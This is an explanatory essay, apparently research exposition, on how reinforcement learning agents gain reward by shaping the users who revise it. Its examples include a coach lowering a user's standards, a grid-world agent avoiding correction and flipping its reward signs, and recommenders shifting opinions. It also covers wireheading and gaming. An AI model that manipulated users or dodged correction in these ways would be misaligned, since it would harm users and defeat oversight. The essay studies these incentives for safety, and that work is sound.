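# Incentives for learning agents to shape the users who adjust their rewards

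## How can users revise an agent's reward, and how can the agent influence them?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number, and people have to decide what earns it. This is easy for games, which come with a score or a winner. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) points out that ordering food, answering email and running a business do not. For such tasks, the user has to supply the reward herself and revise it when it turns out wrong. This makes her part of the world the agent acts on. The agent's behaviour affects how she adjusts the reward, and the new reward steers what the agent learns next. If some of her possible adjustments would bring the agent more reward than others, nudging her towards them would increase its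 reward, whether or not it did the task any better.

### Rewards, policies and time

At each step of time the agent's environment is in some state. For a robot vacuum cleaner the state might be the positions of the dirt and the furniture; for an agent at work in the wider world it has to include people. The agent takes an action, the environment passes to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the present state and that action, and the agent receives a reward. Mathematicians call this set-up a Markov decision process. The agent's policy is its rule for acting, a mapping from what it has observed so far to probabilities for its next action. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the expected value of the total

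$$R_1 + R_2 + \cdots + R_m,$$

where $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $m$ is the horizon, the number of steps that count. The horizon matters a good deal here. If it covers a single afternoon, nothing the agent does to a person today can pay off through next month's ratings. Over a year it can, and the best policy may even give up some reward now in order to have a more generous rater later.

Training can also be online, where the agent learns while it works in the world its rewards come from, or offline, where it learns in a separate phase from data that it or others gathered earlier. Reward tampering is easiest to see online, and this is the only case that Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) model in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, the main source for the distinctions below. They expect many of their results to carry over to offline training in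 some form, but do not work out how. An agent that learns from a fixed log of old ratings cannot change those ratings, but it can learn from the log that certain ways of treating people go together with high ratings, and then treat new people the same way.

The usual theory takes for granted that a designer can put a number on every state so that collecting the largest total amounts to doing the task. Everitt and colleagues drop this assumption and work with two reward functions. The implemented reward is the function that actually scores the agent at a given time. The intended reward is the function that would express what the user wants done. They write the reward as $R(S;\Theta)$, where $S$ is the state and $\Theta$ is a set of parameters, so that at step $t$ the agent collects $R(S_t;\Theta_t)$ while the user would have wished to score it by $R(S_t;\Theta_*)$. The implemented parameters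 $\Theta_t$ carry a time index because people revise them. The intended $\Theta_*$ carries none, since the model assumes one fixed task, and in practice nobody has it in writing. Between steps the implemented reward changes according to

$$P(\Theta_{t+1} \mid \Theta_t, \Theta_*, S_t, A_t).$$

The next reward function depends on the old one, what the user really wants, the agent's action $A_t$, and the state $S_t$. Ideally, it would depend only on the first two. The state includes the user's mood, knowledge and habits, and the agent's earlier actions helped to bring it about.

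### Editing, feedback and live ratings

The simplest way to revise a reward is to edit it. For example, an operator who notices that a warehouse robot drops parcels to save time can add a penalty for drops. Her edit depends on what she has noticed, and it takes effect only if it reaches the robot.

For most tasks nobody can write the reward function, so the user conveys it through feedback. She may demonstrate the task, score attempts, or say which of two attempts she prefers. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict such judgements, and its predictions serve as the agent's implemented reward. Leike and colleagues recommend this arrangement partly because it saves labour. An agent may need weeks of play to learn one Atari game, too much for anyone to rate step by step, and judging an outcome is often easier than producing it.

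A user can freeze a reward model once it is good enough, or go on training it alongside the agent. Freezing worked badly in an experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, which Leike and colleagues reproduce, where a new agent was trained from scratch against a frozen reward model on three Atari games, *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*. The reward from the model kept rising while the actual game score collapsed. A user who is still giving feedback can notice this kind of exploit and penalise it, so Leike and colleagues favour continued feedback. This is sensible advice, but it also lets the agent change the reward model by influencing the user, which it can't do once the model is frozen. Leike and colleagues themselves list the feedback among the parts of the reward process that an agent might interfere with.

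In the last arrangement, the user's satisfaction is itself the reward. She gives a thumbs up or down, or a number of stars, while the agent works, and the agent learns to earn high ratings. David Silver and Richard Sutton propose something close to this, in which agents learn from experience under a reward that users can correct. People are not very good at giving such ratings. Leike and colleagues cite studies in which people who gave number rewards directly let their ratings depend on the agent's current policy, so the same action could earn a different rating depending on how the agent had been behaving. If a user's ratings follow her expectations, an agent that lowers her expectations can earn higher ratings for the same work.

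### Four ways to act on the user

An agent's policy can influence the user in four ways that raise the agent's reward without serving her any better.

- It can change what she wants. A music service plays her one undemanding genre until she asks for nothing else, and from then on every song it picks earns a high mark.
- It can change what she believes about the results. A cleaning robot pushes the dust under the sofa, and she rates the room as clean.
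- It can change what she reports. A shopping assistant offers a coupon for five stars, and she gives five stars while thinking no better of it than before.
- It can avoid her correction. A robot mower that earns points for every stem it cuts keeps to the far side of the hedge, away from the owner who would add a penalty for tulips.

Some of these cases are harder to condemn than others. The woman with the dust under her sofa still wants a clean room and would object if she looked, as would the owner of the tulips. The music listener may not object, because she got what she now likes. An observer who calls this a failure has to appeal to her earlier tastes or to a view of how tastes should form. Using a fixed $\Theta_*$ settles the matter by assumption, since it means judging her new wants by the old task.

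Everitt and colleagues mention computer scientist Stuart Russell's hypothesis that social media recommendation algorithms influence their users' emotional state to generate more "likes". They write that if this is true, and if the algorithms are meant to serve useful content, then tampering already happens. They offer no evidence for either condition.

For the avoidance of correction they give a worked model, which is small enough to describe in full. The agent lives on a grid and can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds there and no rocks, but the reward function starts out with the signs the wrong way round. The agent collects

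$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond},t}\cdot(\text{diamonds in goal}) + \Theta_{\text{rock},t}\cdot(\text{rocks in goal}),$$

with $\Theta_{\text{rock}} = +1$ and $\Theta_{\text{diamond}} = -1$ at the outset. One square of the grid stands for the user. When the agent steps on it, both parameters jump to their intended values. Two further squares flip the sign of one parameter each whenever the agent stands on them. The user's plan for getting the reward put right rests on two conditions, that the agent does not walk around her and that it keeps off the squares that flip the signs. An agent that maximizes the total breaks them. It sees to it that both parameters stand at $+1$, and then pushes rocks and diamonds alike into the goal.

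This calculation finds the best policy on a given map, so it shows that the incentive can exist but not whether any training run would find that policy. The user is just a square that always gives the right answer when the agent reaches it, so the grid covers evasion and the rewriting of parameters but not persuasion.

### Wireheading, false inputs and gaming

All four ways are forms of user shaping, which here means changing a user's preferences, standards or feedback (including by preventing feedback) in a way that raises the agent's reward. User shaping is a form of reward tampering, a term that Leike and colleagues take from Everitt and Hutter's *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (2018). Everitt and colleagues define reward tampering as inappropriate influence by the agent on the process that produces its reward. They distinguish interfering with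 the reward function itself from interfering with the information that goes into it.

An agent can tamper with its reward function without influencing the user. Some versions of a Super Mario game contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code through moves in the game, and a capable enough agent could use it to give itself a higher score. This is commonly called wireheading, after experiments in which rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre kept pressing a lever and forgot to eat and sleep. Some researchers use the term for all reward tampering, which causes some confusion. Leike and colleagues call the known examples somewhat contrived, and good software engineering is a reasonable defence, at least for now, but it doesn't stop an agent from persuading the user.

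Everitt and colleagues call it feedback tampering when the agent instead influences the feedback that trains or updates its reward function. Most user shaping is feedback tampering, but so are some cases where the agent changes nobody's mind, such as when a machine forges a wireless update from its manufacturer.

An agent can feed the reward function false inputs without changing the function itself. A self-driving car might exploit a fault in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and then stop driving. In another of Everitt and colleagues' grid worlds, the reward function counts the diamonds that appear in the goal area, so the agent can stick small pictures of diamonds on its camera lens and be rewarded for them.

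The example of the dust under the sofa shows how hard it is to separate these classes when a person does the scoring. If the user's star rating is itself the reward, then she is the reward function, what she sees is the input, and the robot has falsified that input. If her ratings train a reward model, the same act has corrupted the feedback. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that, by their definition, whether an agent has tampered with its reward function depends on which part of the environment is interpreted as the reward function and on what the user assumed when she set it up. The mathematics of states and actions can't settle this alone. I see this more as a task for the designer than a defect in the definition, since she has to say what counts as the reward function before she can say which protection it needs.

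In gaming, the agent does what the reward function rewards, without any interference, but the function rewards the wrong thing. For example, a robot that is rewarded for moving forward without hitting obstacles, in the hope that it will explore, will soon drive in circles. Leike and colleagues observe that a more accurate reward model would in principle cure gaming, though they regard success in practice as one of the biggest open questions about their approach. Accuracy does not cure user shaping, because a model that perfectly predicts the ratings of a manipulated user will reward the manipulation.

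Gaming a user's ratings and shaping the user can look the same in a single conversation. If a user has always rated flattery highly, an assistant that flatters him is gaming a fixed weakness in his ratings. The assistant is shaping him if its flattery gradually leads him to expect more of it and to rate less flattering answers lower. Telling the two apart requires knowing how his standards changed over time and what they would have been with a different assistant.

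### Early history

The formal literature began with agents that deceive themselves. According to Hibbard (2012) in *Model-based Utility Functions*, Dewey (2011) argued in *Learning What to Value* that reinforcement learners built by humans will alter their environment to get rewards, whether or not this achieves their designers' goals. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent replace its own observations, including its reward signal. Let $p$ be the probability the agent gives to having such a box, let $1$ be the highest possible reward, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it expects without the box. Using the box is worth at least $p$ per step, and leaving it alone is worth at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$, so the agent uses it once $p > 1/(2-\bar r)$. If $\bar r = 0.5$, this threshold is two thirds, and exploration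 can bring $p to that level. Ring and Orseau call these steps arguments rather than proofs. They concluded that agents that seek a goal or seek to predict their inputs would also use the box, and that only an agent that seeks knowledge would not use it all the time. Hibbard proposed computing the agent's utility from a learned model of the world instead of from its raw observations, since faked observations do not improve the modelled world. He supported this with two examples but said he had no proof for a broad class of agents. The delusion box scenario does not include a user who might change her mind. Armstrong (2015) came closer to user shaping in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, where he considered agents that learn their values from programmers or other people over time. He found that such an agent can have a motive to manipulate the process that selects its later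 values, because it acts on its current ones.

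## When does an agent gain by changing the user instead of serving the user?

Suppose a program writes a weekly training plan for a woman who wants to get fit. Each Sunday she rates the plan from 0 to 10, and her rating is the program's reward. A plan that pushes her as hard as she asked gets a 6, and an easy plan gets less. But the program could also spend two weeks lowering her standards, by filling her plans with remarks about how few people keep up a hard routine and how a stroll to the shops counts as exercise. She would be disappointed and rate each of those two plans a 4, but from then on she would be happy with strolls and rate every easy plan a 9.

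Over $n$ weeks, honest coaching earns $6n$. Lowering her standards first earns

$$4 + 4 + 9(n-2) = 9n - 10$$

for any $n$ of at least two.

| Weeks that count | Honest plans | Lowering her standards first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 8 |
| 3 | 18 | 17 |
| 4 | 24 | 26 |
| 10 | 60 | 80 |

The woman and her ratings are the same in every row, and only the horizon changes. Honesty wins by a point over three weeks and loses by two over four. More generally, if shaping takes $k$ weeks, costs $c$ points in each of them and brings $g$ extra points in every week afterwards, it pays when

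$$n > k\left(1 + \frac{c}{g}\right).$$

Here $k = 2$, $c = 2$ and $g = 3$, which puts the threshold at three and a third weeks.

The coach can also gain from shaping that might fail. Suppose the two bad weeks lower her standards only with probability $p$, and if they don't, the coach goes back to honest plans at 6 points a week. Over ten weeks, it gives up 4 points for a chance to gain 24, so its average total is higher with shaping whenever $p$ is above one sixth.

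Many learning agents have no fixed horizon. They multiply a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. A coach that goes on indefinitely loses $2 + 2\gamma$ in the two bad weeks and gains $3\gamma^2/(1-\gamma)$ in the later ones. Shaping the user therefore earns more than serving her when $5\gamma^2 > 2$, or when $\gamma$ is above about 0.63. At that value, a rating five weeks away counts for a tenth of one today, so even a rather short-sighted coach can gain by lowering the user's standards.

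Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a starker case. A recommender can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob as he is now would value the first exposure at −100. It turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he values each later one at +100. If the recommender adds up the values Bob assigns at the time, exposing him at every one of $H$ steps earns

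$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100(H-2),$$

and this is the best policy for any horizon longer than two. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning pursue roughly this kind of total, because they count clicks as they come in, from users in whatever frame of mind they are in by then. They also show that under weak conditions a long enough horizon always creates some incentive to influence the user.

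Carroll and colleagues find that shortening the horizon, which looks like the obvious remedy, can create other incentives to influence people. For example, the coach might send a plan that flatters its user. She rates it 8, recognizes the flattery the following week, and gives the coach 5 from then on. A coach that counts only this week's rating would flatter her to get the 8. One that counts ten weeks would not open with flattery, since $8 + 9 \times 5 = 53$ is less than 60, though it might still try it in week ten.

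A program's horizon can also be longer than it looks. A program that picks one song at a time is still optimizing a month ahead if it chooses each song for its predicted effect on whether the listener still subscribes next month. The training method can matter too. *Population-based training* runs several learners side by side and replaces the weaker ones with copies of the stronger. In the simulated recommendation experiments of *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), recommenders trained this way caused earlier, faster and larger drift in users' interests. In that paper, an incentive is "hidden" when the learner behaves as if it were absent, and a change in training method can make the learner act on it.

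### Causal influence diagrams

The coaching example comes with every rating filled in. A designer seldom has such numbers in advance, but she often knows what can affect what, and she can draw this as a causal influence diagram. The diagram consists of nodes and arrows, and the arrows never form a loop. There are three types of node:

- A square is a decision that the agent makes.
- A circle is a chance variable, which covers everything else that matters, such as the user's standards.
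- A diamond is a utility, a number that the agent tries to make large. If there are several diamonds, the agent maximizes their expected sum.

A solid arrow means that one variable may causally influence another. A dotted arrow into a decision is an information link, which marks something the agent knows when it decides. The agent's policy can depend only on these known variables. If no dotted arrow runs from the woman's diary to the coach's plan, the coach can't read the diary, but it may still infer some of its contents from what it does observe.

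The coach's plan can reach its reward by several routes:

$$\text{plan} \to \text{rating}, \qquad \text{plan} \to \text{fitness} \to \text{rating}, \qquad \text{plan} \to \text{standards} \to \text{rating}.$$

The last route is the worrying one. To define an agent's incentive to use such a route, researchers had to separate what would be useful to control from what the agent can control. *Incentives from a causal perspective* (Everitt, Fox and colleagues) illustrates the difference with Mr Jones, who is deciding whether to water his lawn. He would gain from controlling the weather, but his sprinkler has no effect on it. Under an earlier definition that ignored this limit, a chess program had an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even when it had no means of doing so. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) proposed the control incentive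 to correct this.

Let $D$ be the decision, $X$ the variable in question and $U$ the agent's total utility. Write $X_d$ for the value that $X$ would take if the agent chose $d$. Then $U_{X_d}$ is the utility that would result if $X$ took this value while every other effect of the agent's actual decision stayed as it was. There is a control incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy, some set of observations $o$ with positive probability and some alternative decision $d$ give

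$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d} \mid o] \neq \mathbb{E}[U \mid o].$$

Everitt, Fox and colleagues suggest picturing two copies of the decision, one that affects the world only through $X$ and another that has all the remaining effects. The agent has a control incentive on $X$ if the first copy affects utility.

We can treat the coach's choice of a whole ten-week programme as one decision. Of the two programmes, the one with the higher total, 80, lowers the woman's standards and then sends easy plans. If she received the same plans but had the standards she would have had under honest coaching, she would mark the easy plans down and the total would fall below 80. The coach therefore has a control incentive on her standards.

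The definition uses "not equal" rather than "greater than", so it covers any variable that the agent can affect and that makes a difference to its reward, whichever way the agent gains by moving it. An agent can therefore have a control incentive without gaining from making the user worse off. For example, a coach with a three-week horizon does better with honest plans, but it may still have a control incentive on the user's standards, because it would lose points if they shifted the wrong way.

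*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) renamed the concept "instrumental control incentive", since control of $X$ is a means of obtaining utility. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes this incentive from intention. A control incentive concerns what optimal policies would gain or lose from control over a variable, while intention concerns the agent's reasons for choosing its policy. The coach could have the incentive without ever having represented the woman's standards.

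### What a path can and cannot prove

Checking the definition directly takes numbers, but part of the answer is visible in the diagram. Carey and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision is compatible with a control incentive on $X$ if and only if it contains a directed path

$$D \to \cdots \to X \to \cdots \to U.$$

One can follow the arrows from the decision to the utility and pass through $X$ on the way.

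The incentive requires a path from $D$ to $X$ and a path from $X$ to $U$. If no path leads from $D$ to $X$, then $X$ has the same value whatever the agent decides, so $X_d = X$ and the two expectations are equal. If no path leads from $X$ to $U$, then changing $X$ does not change the utility, and the expectations are again equal. The proof does not depend on the probabilities, so no choice of them can create the incentive when either path is missing.

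The proof of the other direction uses an example in which every variable is 0 or 1. Each variable on the path copies the one before it, and all the others stay at 0. The utility at the end of the path then equals the decision, so the agent chooses 1 and gets a utility of 1. If $X$ instead took the value it has when the agent chooses 0, the utility would be 0, so there is a control incentive on $X$.

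This establishes the incentive in one model that fits the diagram. Other models with the same arrows may lack it, because an arrow only means that one variable *may* depend on another. For example, the woman's standards might be so firm that nothing the coach writes changes them. Everitt and colleagues conclude that a diagram can rule out an instrumental goal but never prove that one exists. If a designer draws the total of the ratings as one diamond, the three-week coach and the ten-week coach have identical diagrams, yet only the ten-week coach gains by lowering the woman's standards.

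Some paths to the reward pass through the agent's own later decisions, and these are usually more benign. Suppose the coach asks the user how hard her last session felt, and her answer affects later ratings only by helping the coach write the next plan. As Everitt and colleagues point out, if every path from a variable to the rewards goes through the agent's own actions, the agent's only instrumental reason to influence that variable is to make it more informative. The coach gains nothing by getting a false answer from her, but it might gain by asking more precisely or by pestering her until she answers.

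The theorem covers one agent that makes one decision, but a real coach makes many. The theorem still applies if the choice of a whole policy counts as a single decision, as above, but then we can no longer say which week's plan the incentive belongs to. The alternative is to study one decision and hold all the others fixed, which poorly describes an agent whose later choices adapt to what has happened.

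### A decision process with a modifiable reward function

The same method applies to the general case where users revise a reward while the agent works. Everitt and colleagues' diagram of this case covers three time steps, with nodes for each state, action and reward, the implemented parameters $\Theta_t$ and the intended parameters $\Theta_*$. Arrows run from $S_t$ and $A_t$ to $S_{t+1}$, from $S_t$ and $\Theta_t$ to $R_t$, and from $\Theta_t$, $\Theta_*$, $S_t$ and $A_t$ to $\Theta_{t+1}$.

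The user hopes that the agent will earn its reward by improving the state of the world, along paths such as

$$A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad A_1 \to S_2 \to S_3 \to R_3.$$

But the diagram also contains

$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to \Theta_3 \to R_3,$$

where the action changes what earns reward. By the criterion, a standard agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function. Everitt and colleagues note that people rarely get any direct benefit from the parameters themselves. A woman who wants to be fit gets little out of having lower standards for fitness.

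The agent can also influence the reward through a longer path, $A_1 \to S_2 \to \Theta_3 \to R_3$, by changing the user's circumstances or mood, which then leads her to revise the reward. Much persuasion probably works this way. A coach cannot directly reset her standards, but it can cause her to miss every target for a month, so that she is ready to be told that targets don't matter. This path takes one more step than the direct one, so a short horizon can rule it out while leaving the direct path open.

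Deleting the arrows from $S_t$ and $A_t$ into $\Theta_{t+1}$ would remove all of these paths, but it would defeat the purpose of letting the user revise the reward. She learns what to correct by seeing what the agent does and what happens as a result. If neither could affect the next reward function, the warehouse operator could not add her penalty for dropped parcels.

In the grid world with rocks and diamonds, which has this structure, one can put numbers on the unwanted path. Take a simple map with one rock, one diamond and room for both in the goal, where the reward again starts at +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds:

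- If the agent leaves the parameters alone, it does best to bring in the rock, for 1 point per step.
- If it steps on the user's square, she corrects both signs, and it does best to bring in the diamond, again for 1 point per step.
- If it steps once on the square that flips the diamond's sign, both objects are worth +1, and it can collect 2 points per step.

The agent gains nothing from the user's correction here, because the correction only exchanges one object worth a point for another. If the agent happened to pass her anyway, the correction would not last, because the agent could then flip the rock's sign back to +1 and still end up with 2 points per step.

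The horizon also matters, since tampering takes time. Suppose the agent needs 6 steps to bring in the rock, or 10 to flip the sign and bring in both objects, and reward counts only once everything is in place. Over $m$ steps, an agent that leaves the parameters alone collects $m - 6$ and one that tampers collects $2(m - 10)$, so tampering yields more reward when $m$ is above 14. On the map that Everitt and colleagues use, some redesigned agents gather diamonds as intended.

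One exception to the tampering incentive is when the implemented reward function already gives the highest possible reward in every state, because the agent then gains nothing by changing it. For example, if a woman rates everything her AI fitness coach does 10 out of 10, the coach has no incentive to change her standards, though it also learns little about fitness from her ratings.

### A recommender that maximizes clicks

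Carey and colleagues apply the criterion to a program that selects social media posts so as to maximize a user's clicks over some period. The program chooses posts with the help of a model of her original opinions. The posts influence her opinions, and her influenced opinions affect what she clicks on. This gives the path

$$\text{posts} \to \text{influenced opinions} \to \text{clicks},$$

so the program may have a control incentive on her opinions. It has none on her original opinions, which were there before it chose anything.

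Carey and colleagues suggest that changing users' opinions could bring more clicks because it may be easier to predict what a more emotional user will click on. They quote Stuart Russell on reinforcement learning in social media: "it changes you in a way that makes you more predictable". They offer no measurements from any platform for this possible mechanism, but the diagram does establish that nothing in the set-up excludes it.

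The program has an incentive to change the user's opinions only if its posts influence them and her new opinions influence its reward. Carey and colleagues think that designers can do little about the first condition, since people are affected by what they read, but that they can choose the reward. In their redesign, the program is rewarded for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's *original* opinions, so it gains nothing by changing them. Everitt, Carey and colleagues add that the program still has a control incentive on the predicted clicks, so it keeps choosing posts that she would have liked anyway.

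The redesign works only if the predictions are free of the influence it is meant to remove. For example, the model might learn from people who spent a week reading angry posts, became angry, and then clicked on more of them. From their records, it would predict that even a calm reader will click on many such posts. A program rewarded with these predictions would show her the angry posts, and she may well become angry, even though her new opinions don't affect its reward. Carey and colleagues warn more generally that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable acts as a proxy for it.

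One proposal is to use a prediction model that treats posts as independent of one another, or to train the model on data from users who each saw only one post. Either would help but would make the predictions less accurate. For example, a model that was never trained on two posts in a row cannot learn that users find a third article about the same football match dull. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) develops the idea of leaving selected paths out of an agent's objective.

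### When the incentive is absent

An agent has no control incentive on a user's standards if its actions cannot affect them or if they cannot affect its reward. The first condition would hold for a coach whose plans are rated by a panel of strangers, provided that the text of a plan does not itself sway the panel. The second would hold for a coach whose reward is based on the user's measured time over five kilometres. That coach gains nothing by making her easier to please, unless being content changes how fast she runs. In both cases, the designer can rule out the incentive by knowing only which variables affect which.

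A myopic agent lacks some of these incentives but keeps others. A theorem in *MONA* (2025) uses the path criterion to show which. When an ordinary reinforcement learning agent chooses an action, it has a control incentive on every state and reward that follows. The *MONA* agent learns from an immediate reward and from approval of the action, and it has a control incentive only on these two scores and on the state that the action leads to. This would rule out the coach's ten-week scheme but not the flattering plan that earns an 8 on Sunday, because the user's mood when she gives the rating is part of the state that the plan leads to.

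Even when the path exists, an agent may gain nothing by shaping the user, and whether it gains has to be calculated. Its influence may be too weak or sacrifice too much reward, or it may already do well by serving the user. Over ten weeks, the coach earns an average of 8 points a week by lowering the user's standards, so it would gain nothing by shaping her if honest plans also earned 8. Over a longer horizon, honest plans have to earn more to compete. Shaping earns 890 points over a hundred weeks, which honest plans would have to average 8.9 a week to match.

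An agent may change the user even when it has no incentive to. Everitt, Carey and colleagues point out that their definition leaves out side effects, so all optimal policies might affect a variable in the same way even though the reward doesn't depend on it. For example, the coach's best plans could all start at six in the morning and wreck the user's social life. The analysis also doesn't measure how strong an incentive is, and it requires the designer to know the causal relationships. Some of these follow from her own design choices, but those that run through a person's mind mostly don't.

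A diagram can also miss an incentive when more than one part of the system adapts. Everitt, Fox and colleagues give the example of an actor-critic system, a common design in which one component, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, scores them. The actor's objective is to get a good score from the critic, and the critic's objective is to predict the actual reward. No path leads from the actor's action through the state to the actor's own objective, so by the criterion for one agent and one decision, the actor has no control incentive on the state. It still behaves as if it had one, because the critic learns to give high scores to actions that lead to rewarding states. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) describes the earlier work on incentives as limited to a single agent and a single decision, and proposes causal models of games as a basis for extending it. The user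 also adapts. She may rate more harshly once she suspects her coach of flattery, and a diagram that draws her as a circle with fixed habits leaves this out.

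## Does training turn the incentive into behaviour?

The fitness coach could gain 20 points over ten weeks by lowering its user's standards, but it would have to learn this in training. The coach must try discouraging plans, training must credit those plans with the higher ratings that come weeks later, and what worked on one user must carry over to others.

Suppose an untrained coach writes a discouraging plan one week in twenty, at random. Suppose also that it follows two such plans in a row with strolls, for a total of 80, and otherwise keeps to honest plans. Of the users who get a discouraging plan in the first week, one in twenty gets another in the second week and brings the coach 20 extra points. The rest cost it 2 points each. Opening with a discouraging plan therefore changes the average total by

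$$\tfrac{1}{20}(20) - \tfrac{19}{20}(2) = -0.9,$$

and training makes such openings rarer. If the coach had written discouraging plans more than one week in eleven, the average would have been positive and training would have made them more common. The best policy is the same in both cases.

A coach that takes last week's plan into account can get out of this trap. Once it has discouraged a user, doing so again clearly increases its reward, so it can learn to give the second discouraging plan before it learns to give the first. Having many users also helps. Out of 10,000, about 25 would start with two discouraging plans. Even if totals vary between users with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average over 25 users has a standard error of 4, so a gain of 20 is easy to detect. But if training credits each plan only with that Sunday's rating, a discouraging plan gets a 4 and the alternative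 gets a 6, however many users there are.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike call an incentive *present* if a behaviour would improve the learner's performance. It is *revealed* if the learner would learn the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* if the learner engages in the behaviour. The coach that gave up on discouraging plans had an incentive that was present but not pursued.

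*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) defines the last stage by comparing two policies learned by the same algorithm, one trained in the actual world and the other in a world where the algorithm's actions have no effect on users' later preferences. If the two policies differ in any state, the algorithm "exploits" user tampering. This definition also includes some harmless behaviour. For example, a coach that drops a joke because the joke puts people off exercise would count as exploiting its users.

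### Habits and goals

Talk of incentives suggests an agent that wants reward, and one objection is that training need not produce such an agent. In REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning method, the update after action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, G\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy $\pi_\theta$, $\alpha$ is a step size and $G$ is the reward credited to the action. The update makes the action more likely in proportion to $G$. The policy doesn't receive $G$ as an input, and nothing in the formula makes the agent care about it. On this view, reward builds habits. A coach that earned its ratings by getting people fit may simply have become good at getting people fit. If it then realized that it could earn more by talking them out of exercise, it would have no reason to do so, and if it had come to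 aim at their fitness it would have a reason not to. Theorems that promise convergence to the reward-maximizing policy usually assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every state, which no agent can do in the real world.

"Reward is not the optimization target", by the forum user TurnTrout, makes this argument. According to a later forum question, "When is reward ever the optimization target", Gwern replied that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The clearest case is an agent that searches through predicted futures for the one with the most reward. Language models also complicate the argument, because they learn about reward from text before their reinforcement learning begins.

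But an agent can shape users without having any goal. If discouraging remarks happen to come before high totals, $G$ is large and the update makes the remarks more common. The objection is stronger against predictions about new situations. A coach with a habit of discouraging remarks will keep making them, while a coach that aims at high ratings might also look for methods it never tried in training.

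### Short-sighted learners with an outer loop

The learner in one of Krueger and colleagues' experiments has a single adjustable number, its tendency to defect, which leaves little room for a goal. It plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. On each step it cooperates ($C$) or defects, and its reward is

$$R_t = [a_{t-1} = C] - \tfrac12\,[a_t = C] - \tfrac12,$$

where a bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. Defecting brings half a point more now and costs a full point on the next step. A learner that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages $-\tfrac12$. Cooperation plays the part of the coach's two bad weeks, a sacrifice that improves the learner's later circumstances. Krueger and colleagues wanted a short-sighted learner, so they set the discount factor $\gamma$ to zero, which gives each move credit for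 its immediate reward only. Trained in this way, the learner almost always defected, as they intended.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training as an outer loop, which at regular intervals replaced the worst fifth of the learners with copies of the best fifth. The discount factor was still zero and the rewards were unchanged, but large populations now often ended up cooperating. They tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, and found more cooperation with larger populations and shorter intervals. A large population is more likely to include a few learners that cooperate by chance. These learners earn more reward because of their own earlier cooperation, so the outer loop copies them.

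This continued even when the outer loop ranked the learners after every step, which gave it a horizon no longer than theirs. In a population of cooperators who each earn 0, a learner that switches to defection earns $\tfrac12$ once and $-\tfrac12$ on every later step. The outer loop may copy the defector while it is ahead, but the defector soon falls to the bottom of the ranking and the outer loop overwrites it. Learners that cooperate on a given step mostly cooperated on the step before, and this correlation is enough for the outer loop to favour them.

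Krueger and colleagues ran two control experiments to separate the effect of a longer view from that of the correlation. With REINFORCE as the outer loop, the learners cooperated only if the interval was longer than one step. The other control had no outer loop and used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value, again with $\gamma = 0$. In 10 of 30 runs the learner came to cooperate most of the time, because its current move usually matched its previous one. This happened only when the learner started with an artificial memory of defection and a fixed first state. Otherwise it always came to defect. Still, setting the discount factor to zero doesn't guarantee a short-sighted agent.

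The same thing happened in a test where the learner only makes predictions. It guesses two random numbers that both average zero, so guessing 0 for each minimises the expected error on the current step. But if its guess for the second number is above 0.5, the first number will be exactly 0 on the next step. Guessing just above 0.5 adds a little over 0.25 to the expected squared error now and reduces it by $\sigma^2$, the variance of the first number, on the next step. This lowers the total error in the long run if $\sigma^2$ is clearly above 0.25. Ordinary training did not teach the learner to do this, but population-based training with large populations often did.

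As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping*, which moves the learners through parallel copies of the environment in a fixed rotation. If a learner gives up reward now to get more later, it has moved to another copy by the time the later reward arrives, and a rival receives it. For example, if ten coaches rotate weekly among ten users, a coach that lowers a user's standards makes her easier for the next coach to please. In both tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to near the level seen without an outer loop, although 10 learners ranked at every step still cooperated up to 20% of the time. The method works because the learners compete, and a single coach that serves every user and learns from all their ratings would have no rivals.

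Swapping also failed in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, which has ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing readers a type of article makes them more interested in it, and readers who like what they see come back more often. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left. Population-based training had increased the drift in readers' interests, and swapping the recommenders did not noticeably reduce it. Krueger and colleagues think swapping doesn't suit this environment, because the copies of the recommender diverge and the best recommendations for one readership may be wrong for another.

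Readers drift in this simulation by design, so the finding is about how much drift the outer loop of population-based training adds. It added drift only among recommenders with an accuracy above 60%. Below that, it was associated with less drift than ordinary training, so a trial with a weak recommender could have been falsely reassuring.

### Recommenders with simulated users

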